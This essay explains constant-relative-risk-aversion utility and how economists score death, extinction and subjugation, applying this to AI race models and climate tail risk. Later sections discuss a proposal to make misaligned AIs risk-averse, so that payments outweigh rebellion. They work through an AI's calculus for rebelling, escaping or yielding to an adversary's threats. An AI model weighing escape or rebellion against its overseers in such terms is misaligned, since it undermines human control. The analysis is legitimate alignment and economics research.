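# Placing death, extinction and total subjugation on a constant-relative-risk-aversion utility scale

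## What does constant relative risk aversion assume, and which outcomes must it rank?

Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) is a property of a family of formulas that economists use to convert a person's consumption into a measure of well-being, or utility. They use these formulas to study saving, insurance, investment and growth. In *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, Wakker (2008) calls this family the most widely used for fitting utility functions to data, and says that its characteristics are little understood and have led to many misunderstandings.

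The formulas take one input, the amount that a living person consumes. That is enough to study pensions, but not to answer some questions that economists now ask about artificial intelligence. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking in exchange for much faster growth. A state deciding whether to race a rival to advanced AI faces a similar question when the race could end in extinction or in the rival's permanent rule. Answering such questions requires utility values for a person's death, for human extinction and for life under a rival's complete control. CRRA utility does not supply these, and for many common parameter values it falls toward minus infinity as consumption nears zero. Modellers choose the missing values themselves, by setting a lower bound on utility or assigning death a separate value.

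### Expected utility and the formula

The standard rule for choosing between uncertain options is to pick the one with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. An option that gives consumption c₁ with probability p, and c₂ otherwise, has expected utility p·u(c₁) + (1 − p)·u(c₂).

If the utility function u is a straight line, only the average payoff matters. If u is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, an agent can prefer a sure amount to a gamble with a higher average. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper that proposes training AI systems to have such preferences, uses the example of an agent that takes $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100, which is worth $50 on average. If the agent has no other money and u(c) = 2√c, the sure $40 has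 a utility of 12.6, and the gamble has an expected utility of half of 20, which is 10.

Relative risk aversion measures how strongly the curve bends. Its definition is −c·u″(c)/u′(c), where u′ is marginal utility (what a little more consumption adds) and u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes. In words, it is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. CRRA is the assumption that this number, γ, is the same at every level of consumption. Marginal utility must then be proportional to c^(−γ), and adding it up gives

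u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ ≠ 1, and u(c) = log c when γ = 1.

Here log means the natural logarithm. Some papers subtract 1 from the numerator, which makes the formula converge to log c as γ approaches 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) does this, with θ in place of γ.

A constant γ means that a person accepts the same proportional gambles whether they live on $1,000 a year or $1 million. With γ = 0.5, they accept a coin flip that either doubles their consumption or cuts it by some fraction, as long as that fraction is below 66%. The limit is 50% for log utility, 33% for γ = 2 and 24% for γ = 3.

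Constant relative risk aversion may be a tolerable approximation over ordinary incomes, but AI scenarios require applying it to a far wider range. The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* points out that log utility values a move from $100,000 to $200,000 a year exactly as much as a move from $100 million to $200 million, while most people earning $100,000 would be far more motivated by the first. It concludes that utility functions that ignore a person's starting point are unreliable across vast differences in wealth. Part of this problem is specific to log utility, where γ = 1. With γ = 2, the second doubling is worth a thousandth of the first.

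### Where the scale ends

The table gives u(c) from the formula without any added constant, with today's consumption set to 1.

| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4.61 | −0.01 | −0.00005 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 2.30 | −0.1 | −0.005 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | −2.30 | −10 | −50 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | −4.61 | −100 | −5,000 |

Only differences within a column are meaningful. The negative numbers on the right do not mean that life is bad, and a 20 in one column is not better than a 4.61 in the next.

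With γ below 1, utility is zero at zero consumption and grows without limit. Log utility has no limit in either direction, though it rises very slowly. With γ above 1, utility has an upper limit but no lower one. In the γ = 2 column, utility can't exceed 0, so a person at today's level can gain at most 1 unit, however rich they become, but would lose 9 units if their consumption fell to a tenth of today's. They would therefore refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of that fall, whatever the prize. With γ = 3, the limit is 1%. With log utility or any γ below 1, a large enough prize makes up for any chance of the same fall short of certainty.

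The ceiling on utility has a large effect in models of AI because AI could bring very large gains in consumption. Jones notes that infinite consumption yields finite utility when γ is above 1, but infinite utility when γ is at or below 1. Growiec and Prettner run their model with γ at 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2, a range they think comfortably covers reasonable estimates, and they prefer values above 1. A modeller who accepts their reading of the evidence therefore gets a utility function with a ceiling but no floor.

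A risk-averse utility function can give losing everything a finite score. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends constant absolute risk aversion, with u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) for wealth w, which is 0 at zero wealth and rises towards a ceiling of 1. Under constant relative risk aversion with γ of 1 (log utility) or more, each tenfold cut in consumption lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. Falling from a hundredth of today's consumption to a thousandth hurts as much as falling from a tenth to a hundredth under log utility, and more with a higher γ. Because consumption can be cut tenfold any number of times without reaching zero, utility falls without limit towards minus infinity.

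### Added constants, and why zero consumption is not death

Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which option it ranks higher, as long as every outcome leaves the person alive. With γ = 2 and an added constant k, utility is u(c) = k − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Staying at today's level gives a utility of k − 1. A gamble with a 90% chance of a hundredfold increase and a 10% chance of a fall to half of today's level gives an expected utility of 0.9(k − 0.01) + 0.1(k − 2) = k − 0.209. The probabilities add up to one, so each total contains exactly one k, and the gamble is better for every value of k.

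If the bad branch is instead death, scored as 0, staying still scores k − 1 and the gamble scores 0.9(k − 0.01). The constant k now acts as a reward for surviving, which the gamble gives only nine times in ten. If k is 5, the gamble scores higher, at 4.49 against 4. If k is 20, staying still scores higher, at 19 against 17.99. If k is 0, both options are worse than certain death, because every life scores below zero.

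Jones also calls the choice of zero for death a "free normalization", since adding the same amount to the utility of death and to every utility of living changes no decision. Decisions do depend on the distance between the utility of death and the utilities of living, which he sets with a constant, ū, added to the utility of being alive.

Leaving the constant out still fixes some distance between death and life, but by accident. With log utility and today's consumption as the unit, today's standard of living scores 0, so a death score of 0 would make an average life as good as no life. Measuring consumption in dollars instead, at the roughly $40,000 a year that Jones uses for the United States, gives the same life a score of 10.6, although nobody's preferences have changed. The −1 that Growiec and Prettner subtract has a similar effect. It sets utility to zero at a consumption of 1, and because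 they also let utility drop to zero at death, they interpret 1 as bare subsistence and keep consumption from falling below it.

Because c measures consumption during a life, c = 0 describes a year that somebody lives through without food or shelter. A dead person has no such year, so death shouldn't be entered as c = 0, even though the dead consume nothing. Doing so would also put death at 0 when γ = 0.5 and at minus infinity when γ is 1 or more, so a modest difference in someone's attitude to gambles over income would turn death from a bounded loss into an infinite one. I can't see why attitudes to income gambles and to death should be linked in this way, since two people could easily fear death equally and still disagree about the coin flip.

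Growiec and Prettner give a related warning about their own results. Under CRRA, one parameter determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity will accept, and it is not obvious that a single parameter should do so.

### The outcomes of a race

Consider one of two rival powers, each able to build advanced AI. It can race, which means pushing ahead to get there first, or it can practise restraint, which means holding back in return for a share of the benefits. Four outcomes matter:

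- a share: both sides hold back, and each gets a large part of what AI eventually produces;
- victory: the power wins the race, keeps control of its AI and takes most of the gains;
- subjugation: the power survives under its rival's complete and lasting control, with little or no say over resources;
- extinction: somebody loses control of the technology and everyone dies.

Restraint leads to a share, with some probability q that the rival cheats and subjugation follows. Racing leads to victory, subjugation or extinction, with probabilities that add up to one. The two totals are

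restraint: (1 − q)·u(share) + q·U(subjugation)

racing: p₁·u(victory) + p₂·U(subjugation) + p₃·U(extinction)

Here u is the CRRA formula, and U is a score that the modeller has to supply. The formula can place a share and a victory because each has a consumption level, but it can't place extinction, which has none. Subjugation is awkward to place because subjugated people do consume something, perhaps quite a lot, but the formula measures only that consumption, not the loss of any say over it. The set-up is also simplified, since a rival that races alone could cause extinction too, and a fuller version would add that branch to restraint.

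Most published models of AI races specify payoffs directly instead of using a CRRA function, and they differ in which of these outcomes they treat as distinct. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-maximizing firms. A rival's progress lowers a firm's profit but never to zero, whereas a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Falling behind is therefore always better than disaster in this model, and subjugation is not a separate outcome.

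In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat subordination to a rival and AI catastrophe as separate outcomes. They set a safe victory at 1, let the size of the winner's advantage determine how much the loser keeps, and give uncontrolled AI its own utility loss, which may exceed 1. They include this loss so that catastrophe can be worse than subordination, and find that both states prefer to pause once this loss is large enough. Growiec and Prettner, who study AI takeover rather than a race between states, count extinction and permanent human disempowerment together as "doom".

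Concave utility usually favours a sure share of an enormous prize over a gamble for all of it, because the second half of the prize adds little utility, while losing the first half removes a great deal. That conclusion depends on how the modeller scores the worst outcomes and on which option makes them more likely.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* illustrates the usual case with two actors and a thousandfold increase in total resources. If they start out equal, an even split gives each 1,000 times what it has now, and a 90% share gives 1,800 times. If a failed attempt to take 90% leaves an actor where it is today, an actor with linear utility needs a 56% chance of success to prefer the attempt to an even split. The required chance is 74% with γ = 0.5, 92% with log utility and 99.96% with γ = 2. If failure instead cuts consumption to a hundredth of today's level, the required chance with log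 utility rises to 95%. If failure means death, the required chance can't be calculated until death is assigned a utility.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the opposite case. In its example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. A state that cares above all about its own survival scores both outcomes as the worst case, so it races, because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst case to a 20% chance. Katzke and Futerman contrast this ranking with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who held that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending mankind. They argue that both states would do better to cooperate.

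If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back carries a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of subjugation, while building carries a 10% risk of extinction. If every other outcome is scored equally, building is the better choice only when extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as subjugation.

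## What happens if a zero outcome is left at minus infinity, and what does a floor change?

The choice between building and holding back in Katzke and Futerman's example depends on how much worse extinction is than subjugation, so both need finite scores. With the same probabilities, the state builds if only subjugation scores minus infinity and holds back if only extinction does. When γ is 1 or more, entering either outcome as zero consumption gives it a score of minus infinity.

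### How one very low score takes over the decision

Give the worst outcome a score of −L and let L grow. Suppose that subjugation is the worst outcome, and that a share scores 10, victory 11 and extinction 0. Under restraint, the rival cheats with a probability of 20%. A race ends in victory with a probability of 35%, in subjugation with 15% and in extinction with 50%. The totals are

restraint: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L = 8 − 0.2L

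racing: 0.35 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.15 × L = 3.85 − 0.15L

With L at 20, restraint scores 4 and racing scores 0.85. The two scores are equal when L is 83. With L at 1,000, restraint scores −192 and racing scores −146, so racing is the better choice under the model, even though it has an even chance of killing everyone.

As L grows, the other terms stay fixed, so the option with the smaller chance of subjugation eventually has the higher expected utility. Suppose the race is far worse, with an 80% chance of extinction, a 19% chance of subjugation and a 1% chance of victory. Racing still beats restraint once L passes 789, because restraint carries a 20% chance of subjugation. In the limit, maximising expected utility means minimising the probability of the worst outcome, so any risk of extinction is acceptable if it lowers the chance of subjugation.

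Under this rule, an option that is certain to kill everyone beats every option with some chance of subjugation, because extinction rules subjugation out. A person might sincerely hold that view, but a modeller who enters subjugation as zero consumption in a log function adopts it without argument.

If extinction is the worst outcome instead, the rule forbids any added risk of it. A race with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worse than restraint with no such chance, whatever the race would win and however likely the rival is to cheat. But if the state believes that a rival racing alone would bring the larger risk of extinction, the state must race under the rule.

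All of this holds for a very large but finite L. At minus infinity itself, 20% of minus infinity and 15% of minus infinity are both minus infinity, so expected utility does not rank the two options. The modeller has to add "minimise the probability" as an extra rule. Risks that neither option affects cause the same problem. With a finite L, a small chance that an asteroid kills everyone adds the same amount to both totals if it is independent of the choice and equally bad in every branch, so it does not affect the comparison. With minus infinity, the asteroid risk alone makes both totals minus infinity, so expected utility does not rank an otherwise safe race above a reckless one.

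### The continuity axiom and the case for bounded utility

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. This is the standard justification for expected utility. One of the axioms, continuity, rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Continuity requires a gamble between A and C to be better than B if the chance of A is high enough, and worse than B if the chance of C is high enough.

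Let A be an evening at the cinema, B an evening at home and C death. Many people would at first deny that any chance of death is small enough to make the cinema worthwhile, but they do drive there. If C scores minus infinity, no gamble that includes C can beat B, which violates the continuity axiom. An agent can still have orderly preferences without continuity if it compares options first by their chance of the worst outcome and considers everything else only to break ties. But such an agent can't rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and its choices are hard to defend.

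Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, considers a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, society should pay even when the probability of a hit is 10^−20 or 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus calls this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them is prohibitively expensive. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely bad.

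Excluding zero consumption guarantees a finite expected utility only if the gamble has finitely many outcomes. Every positive level of consumption has a finite CRRA utility, but with infinitely many outcomes the expected utility can still be infinite. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used log utility to explain why nobody pays a fortune to play a game in which the prize doubles with each toss of a coin. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that faster-growing prizes revive the puzzle for any utility function without an upper limit. Similarly, if utility has no lower limit, a gamble whose outcomes shrink towards zero fast enough has an expected utility of minus infinity, even though none of them is zero.

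In one gamble, a person tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and each toss, including the last, halves their consumption. They keep half of today's consumption with probability 1/2, a quarter with probability 1/4, and so on. On average they keep a third, and they never reach zero. With γ = 2, utility is −1/c, where c is the fraction of today's consumption that remains. Each possible number of tosses therefore adds exactly −1 to expected utility. A three-toss game, for example, has probability 1/8 and utility −8. Because the number of tosses has no upper limit, expected utility is minus infinity, and the person would rather live for certain on a billionth of today's consumption.

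A floor stops consumption from falling below some minimum. For floors of 10, 20 and 40 halvings, the table gives the guaranteed level of consumption, as a fraction of today's, that is exactly as good as playing the game.

| Lowest possible consumption | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about a thousandth | 1/4 | 1/11 | 1/55 |
| about a millionth | 1/4 | 1/21 | 1/1,774 |
| about a trillionth | 1/4 | 1/41 | 1/1,800,000 |
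| no floor | 1/4 | none | none |

Under log utility the floor makes almost no difference to this game, because each further halving of consumption lowers utility by the same amount and is half as likely as the one before. With γ = 2 the floor always matters, though lowering it from a thousandth to a trillionth only divides the answer by about four. With γ = 3 the floor determines nearly everything. Log utility can also give minus infinity if consumption falls faster than by halves. For example, this would happen if the exponent doubled with each toss, so that consumption went from e^−2 to e^−4 to e^−8.

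Kenneth Arrow argued that if the axioms are to cover gambles with endlessly many outcomes, utility needs both an upper and a lower bound. He concluded that relative risk aversion can't settle above 1 as consumption nears zero, or below 1 as consumption grows without limit. No CRRA function has both bounds, so anyone who accepts Arrow's argument has to give up constant relative risk aversion at some levels of consumption, and adding a floor does this at the lowest levels.

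One could reply that no real gamble has infinitely many outcomes, and that economists should restrict the gambles instead of the utility function. Whether they can do so became a practical dispute in climate economics.

### The dismal theorem

The coin game's probabilities are invented, but John Geweke showed in 2001 that ordinary statistical practice can produce the same result. In Nordhaus's summary of the argument, Geweke makes the common assumption that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Expected CRRA utility is then finite for every γ if economists know the mean and spread, but minus infinity for any γ above 1 if they have to estimate both from data by Bayesian methods.

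A forecaster who is unsure of the spread has to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The average is a Student's t distribution, which looks almost the same as a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. Under a bell curve, as the fall in log consumption gets larger, its probability shrinks faster than the loss of CRRA utility grows. Under Student's t, the probability shrinks only as a power of the size of the fall, while the loss grows exponentially. More data make the tail thinner, but never thin enough to make expected utility finite. Geweke's result doesn't apply to log utility, because the loss then grows only in proportion to the fall.

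Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, built a general result on this mechanism. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Future consumption is net of climate damage, and the spread of its growth rate is unknown. Weitzman asks how much present consumption people would give up for one extra, certain unit of future consumption. The answer depends on expected marginal utility, which reacts to very low consumption more strongly than utility does. He found that the amount is infinite for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number, including log utility.

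To get a usable answer, Weitzman sets a lower bound D on consumption, where D stands for death. He does not simply pick a number for it. He starts from λ, a parameter that measures how much extra consumption a person requires in return for a small risk of death, divided by the size of the risk. If λ is 100, a person accepts a 0.1% risk of death in return for about 10% more consumption for the year. He then finds the floor that produces this behaviour:

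D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ − 1))

With γ = 2, the floor D is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, which I take to be $40,000 a year. Weitzman considers a λ of 100 roughly consistent with estimates for individual lives. That puts the floor at about 1%, or $400 a year, which somebody might just be able to live on. He thinks λ for the end of civilisation is presumably much higher. A λ of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%, or $40 a year, which nobody could live on. D is then no longer a starvation level and only serves to make death as bad as λ requires.

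The bound makes every answer finite but does not settle much, which is why Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. As λ rises and the floor drops, the value of a certain unit of future consumption grows without limit, however much data there is. In his example, a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of ending all life. With γ = 2 and λ = 1,000, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. The figure is 33% when λ is 100 and 98% when λ is 10,000. Weitzman thinks the most one can hope for is to know λ to within a factor of ten, so the answer could fall anywhere in that range.

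### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem's conditions are limited and fail in many uncertain situations. A simplified version in his 2010 draft shows why fat tails do not make expected utility minus infinity unless they are very fat or risk aversion is very strong. Suppose that a collapse ten times as deep is a hundred times less likely. With γ = 2.5, the utility loss is about 32 times as large, so deeper collapses add less and less to the total, which is finite. With γ = 3.5, the loss is about 316 times as large, and the total is minus infinity.

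Nordhaus also looked for such tails in two databases of past disasters in which consumption fell sharply, but the tail did not seem fat enough to trigger the theorem. Another objection is that the theorem does not compare policies, and a terrible tail matters to a decision only if the decision changes it. If no policy can stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much governments spend on asteroids.

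To show what it means for tails to dominate a decision, Nordhaus describes a planner who decides how close to a fault line people may build. The planner first considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, then adds those with a 0.1% chance, then even rarer ones. Usually the recommended distance soon stops changing. If it instead keeps growing without limit, from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and so on, there is no best policy. A modeller can test a floor in the same way, by lowering it repeatedly and checking whether the recommendation stops changing.

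Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that removing the infinity is easy but does not solve the problem. A modeller can bound utility, cut off the tail or assume a thinner one. Each fix replaces infinity with a large number that depends on obscure details of the fix. Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses a CRRA function in all his own climate modelling, with a γ of 2 in his standard model. If that function behaves absurdly at the extremes, Nordhaus's policy advice depends on an uncertain choice of function too.

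This last reply is persuasive about utility functions, but it does not answer the point about policy. That point applies to AI races too, where what matters is how much racing changes the chance of the worst outcomes. Evidence from past economic disasters is less useful for races, because the concern about them does not depend on a fat tail. In examples like Katzke and Futerman's, the worst outcomes have probabilities of 2% to 18%, so giving them a very low score affects the result directly, and a better estimate of the distribution of ordinary slumps would not change that.

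Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, found that expected utility gives catastrophes either too much weight or too little. With a plausible level of risk aversion, a catastrophe can dominate the evaluation of a project even if its probability is negligible, which they call the tyranny of catastrophic risk. With low risk aversion, the catastrophe loses all influence as its probability goes to zero, which they also find ethically unacceptable. The coin game has examples of both, since longer games are less likely and end worse. With γ = 3, longer games contribute more and more to expected utility, while under log utility their contribution shrinks toward zero. In their 2010 discussion paper, Buchholz and Schymura conclude that avoiding the tyranny would take an implausibly low degree of risk aversion. They add that most alternatives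 to expected utility give catastrophes more weight and could make the problem worse.

The other way to avoid infinite expected utility is to change the utility function. *Expected utility and catastrophic consumption risk* (2016) derives necessary and sufficient conditions on the utility function that keep expected utility and expected marginal utility finite even when the distribution has heavy tails. However, finite answers are not necessarily robust. Those produced by Weitzman's own floor range from 33% to 98%.

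### A sure half against everything

A floor's effect is easiest to see in a choice between two options. Let 1 stand for the whole prize. A player can take half of it for certain, or gamble on winning all of it with probability p, and otherwise fall to a floor of ε. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of losing, 1 − p, is smaller than

[u(1) − u(0.5)] / [u(1) − u(ε)]

The numerator is the utility the player gains by having everything instead of half. The denominator is the difference between the utility of having everything and the floor. The table shows the chance of winning that the player needs.

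| Floor ε | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 10^−6 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.999999 |
| 10^−12 | 0.71 | 0.975 | 0.999999999999 |

The floor affects only the denominator of the fraction. With γ = 0.5, utility never falls below zero, so lowering the floor from a millionth to a trillionth changes almost nothing. Even with a floor of exactly zero, the required chance of winning is only 71%.

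Under log utility, the denominator is the logarithm of 1/ε. Lowering the floor ε from a millionth to a trillionth doubles the denominator, which halves the acceptable chance of losing from 5% to 2.5%. As the floor approaches zero, the acceptable chance of losing also approaches zero, but slowly. In this example, a modeller who is wrong about the floor by a factor of a million changes the required chance of winning by only 2.5 percentage points.

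With γ = 2 and a floor of ε, the denominator is 1/ε − 1. Lowering the floor tenfold lowers the acceptable chance of losing about tenfold, and for low floors the two numbers are almost equal. A floor of one millionth means a tolerated risk of about one in a million, so by choosing the floor the modeller has in effect chosen the acceptable risk.

Because the floor is a fraction of the prize, a very low ε does not have to mean misery. If AI could multiply consumption by a thousand, a loser who goes on living as people do today has an ε of 0.001. The required chance of winning is then 90% under log utility and 99.9% with γ = 2, even though the loser is no worse off than people are today. With Growiec and Prettner's floor of a dollar a year, and today's consumption at $40,000, the required chance under log utility rises to 96%.

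A state that holds back from a race can seldom be certain of getting half, because the other side may cheat. Suppose the other side cheats with probability q, and the cheated state falls to the same floor as the loser of a race. If r is the fraction above, racing is better when the chance of losing the race is below q + (1 − q)r. With log utility, q at 20% and a floor of 0.01, a state should race if its chance of winning is above 68%. The threshold is 76% with a floor of 10^−6 and 78% with a floor of 10^−12. A state that puts its chance of winning at 77% should therefore race if the floor is 10^−6 and hold back if it is 10^−12. As the floor goes to zero, so does r, and the rule approaches "minimise the probability", with a threshold of 80%, where racing and restraint carry the same chance of ending at the floor.

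When a state instead gambles today's consumption for something larger, and γ is above 1, the ceiling on utility limits the chance of ruin it will accept, however large the prize. If the floor is a fraction ε of today's consumption, that limit is ε^(γ−1). A floor of 1% therefore allows a 1% chance of ruin with γ = 2 and a 0.01% chance with γ = 3. Under log utility, the limit also depends on the size of the prize. For a thousandfold gain, the state accepts up to a 60% chance of falling to 1% of today's consumption, a 33% chance of falling to a millionth, or a 20% chance of falling to a trillionth.

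A modeller can also put the floor on utility, for example by letting nothing score below −100. For any single value of γ, this is equivalent to a floor on consumption, but the equivalent consumption level changes with γ. A utility of −100 corresponds to 1% of today's consumption when γ is 2, 7% when γ is 3, and a fraction of about 4 × 10^−44 under log utility. Someone who runs the same model with different values of γ therefore has to choose which floor to hold fixed, and that choice affects how much the results appear to depend on γ.

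The two floors also rest on different kinds of claim. A floor under consumption can be a claim about biology, that nobody survives on less. That floor applies only to the living, so it doesn't determine the score of death. A floor under utility is a claim about values, that nothing could be worse than this. Either way, everything at or below the floor gets the same score. A player who has already reached it can't lose any more utility, so they will accept any gamble with some chance of an improvement.

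### A floor that a designer chooses

Economists who model people try to find out where the floor is, but someone training an AI system can try to choose it. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes doing this with a utility function bounded between 0 and 1, so that a misaligned AI prefers small payments to rebellion. In the main example, u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), with w in dollars. The AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and its developers a 51% chance of honouring a promised payment. A payment of about $394 is then enough to make it prefer the payment, however much a successful rebellion would bring, because utility can't exceed 1.

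This AI is still very cautious about losing everything, even though its utility at zero resources has a lower bound. With $1,000, its utility is 0.99995 out of a maximum of 1, so it can gain at most 0.00005 but could lose 0.99995. It therefore refuses any gamble with more than about a one-in-22,000 chance of ending at zero, whatever the prize. Because its utility is already so close to the maximum, the worst outcome affects its choices almost as strongly as an infinitely bad one would.

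The bound also disappears if the AI wants resources only to get something else. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its utility is the same function, applied to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. That difference can be negative, and utility then falls exponentially. With 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, utility is about −485 million. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

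*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that such an AI would still cooperate rather than rebel to take control and prevent the catastrophe. In its worked example, an independent catastrophe of 2,000 red paperclips has a probability of 20%. A successful rebellion prevents it, so rebelling leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance that the catastrophe happens and the AI has no payment, and a 10.2% chance that it happens but the AI has spent its payment on 394 blue paperclips. That purchase removes about 98% of the loss, so cooperating is slightly better for the AI. The AI is close to minimising the probability of the worst outcome, which here is a catastrophe without payment.

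A commenter on the proposal objected that this makes the AI easy to threaten. Suppose a foreign adversary threatens to destroy the AI's data centres and leave it with nothing unless it helps them in secret. If zero resources is the worst outcome, and avoiding it outweighs everything else, the AI seems bound to comply. The reply is that the developers can also take away the AI's resources, and more credibly, because they can see most of what it does, they pay it, and they can build up a record of keeping their word. The adversary sees less, might fail to carry out the strike, and might not exist, since the threat could be a test.

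The objector then pointed out that in this case the AI obeys mainly from fear of its own developers, who could cut it off by mistake or after a change of policy. Over a long period, that danger could exceed the one-time risk of getting caught while escaping. The reply is that, because of the shape of its utility curve, an AI with α = 0.01 cares about little beyond its next $400 or so. At $10 a day, it will very probably earn that before the developers do anything disastrous, whereas an escape attempt puts those earnings at risk immediately.

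The paperclip version of the threat is harder to answer. An adversary could promise to make a vast number of red paperclips and then destroy the Earth, so that no payment could offset the damage. The AI would then compare only how likely the threat is to come true if it refuses and if it complies. The threat works as long as the first probability is larger, even if both are tiny. The proposed defence is for developers to pay the AI extra for reporting threats, so that it has some way to soften the outcome. That would not help here, because no payment can offset the damage.

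## How can death be given its own value on the scale?

A floor makes the utility of death finite by treating death as a very low level of consumption. Economists who study health and safety usually give death its own utility instead, set at zero, and adjust the utility of living until the model matches the trades people make between money and risks to their lives. Jones used this method in his study of AI, but it is decades older.

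### Setting death to zero

Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, considers a person with no heirs and no concern for others. The person survives with probability p and gets utility a(c) from consuming c. Rosen gives death a constant utility, M. Expected utility is then

p·a(c) + (1 − p)·M

Subtracting M from both outcomes changes no choice and leaves p·u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M. Death now scores zero, and u(c) measures how much better it is to live on c than to be dead. With constant relative risk aversion,

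u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ ≠ 1, and u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The modeller has to find the constant ū. When γ is above 1, ū must be positive, or every life would score below death. Hall and Jones's *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* says that many earlier studies of longevity kept γ between zero and one because they left the constant out.

In the simplest model in Hall and Jones's paper, lifetime utility is the utility of a year multiplied by life expectancy. Suppose a person expects 40 more years, each with a utility of 6. One extra year adds 6, as much as raising the utility of every year by 0.15. If the modeller adds 10 to the constant, each year has a utility of 16, so an extra year adds 16, as much as raising the utility of every year by 0.4. Extra consumption adds as much utility as before, so the person will now give up more consumption to live longer.

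### Fitting the constant to a value of life

To choose ū, modellers use the value of a year of life, v(c). A year on consumption c gives utility u(c). Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts this into dollars, and dividing by c then expresses it in years of current consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c)·c]

Under CRRA, u′(c) is c^(−γ), so u′(c)·c is c^(1−γ). Dividing both terms of u(c) by c^(1−γ) gives

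v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ) when γ ≠ 1, and v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Jones values a year of life for the average American at about $250,000, or about six years of consumption at $40,000 a year. With today's consumption as the unit, c is 1 and v(1) is ū + 1/(1−γ). Setting this equal to 6 gives ū = 6 + 1/(γ−1), which is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. Under log utility, ū is 6.

In all three cases, a year at today's level of consumption scores 6. With any of these utility functions, a person on $40,000 a year would accept a 1% chance of losing the coming year in return for about 6% more consumption during it, or $2,400. The functions therefore imply about the same trade-offs for small risks to that person, but different ones for large risks and for people who are much richer or poorer.

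Fitting ū also stops the choice of unit from affecting decisions. Under log utility, measuring consumption in dollars changes the fitted ū from 6 to −4.6, but every life stays the same distance above or below death.

The table shows what follows from a v of 6 at $40,000 a year.

| | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ū | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Break-even consumption, where living is exactly as good as being dead | $99 | $5,700 | $11,100 |
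| Consumption at which a year of life is worth one year's consumption | $270 | $11,400 | $19,200 |
| Largest risk of death that any gain can compensate, starting from $40,000 | no limit short of certainty | 1/7 | 1/13 |

### The largest risk that riches can compensate

Suppose that a person on $40,000 a year can take a gamble that kills them at once with probability p and otherwise multiplies their consumption by k for the rest of their life. The number of years they have left multiplies both options equally, so it cancels. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p)·u(k) is greater than 6, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/u(k).

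| Consumption multiplied by | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| no limit | approaches 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With γ above 1, utility cannot exceed ū, so the acceptable risk stays below 1 − 6/ū, which is 1/7 for γ = 2 and 1/13 for γ = 3. With γ = 3, doubling consumption justifies more than three quarters of the risk that unlimited wealth would justify. This limit on utility also explains why Jones finds little tolerance for extinction risk when γ is 2 or more.

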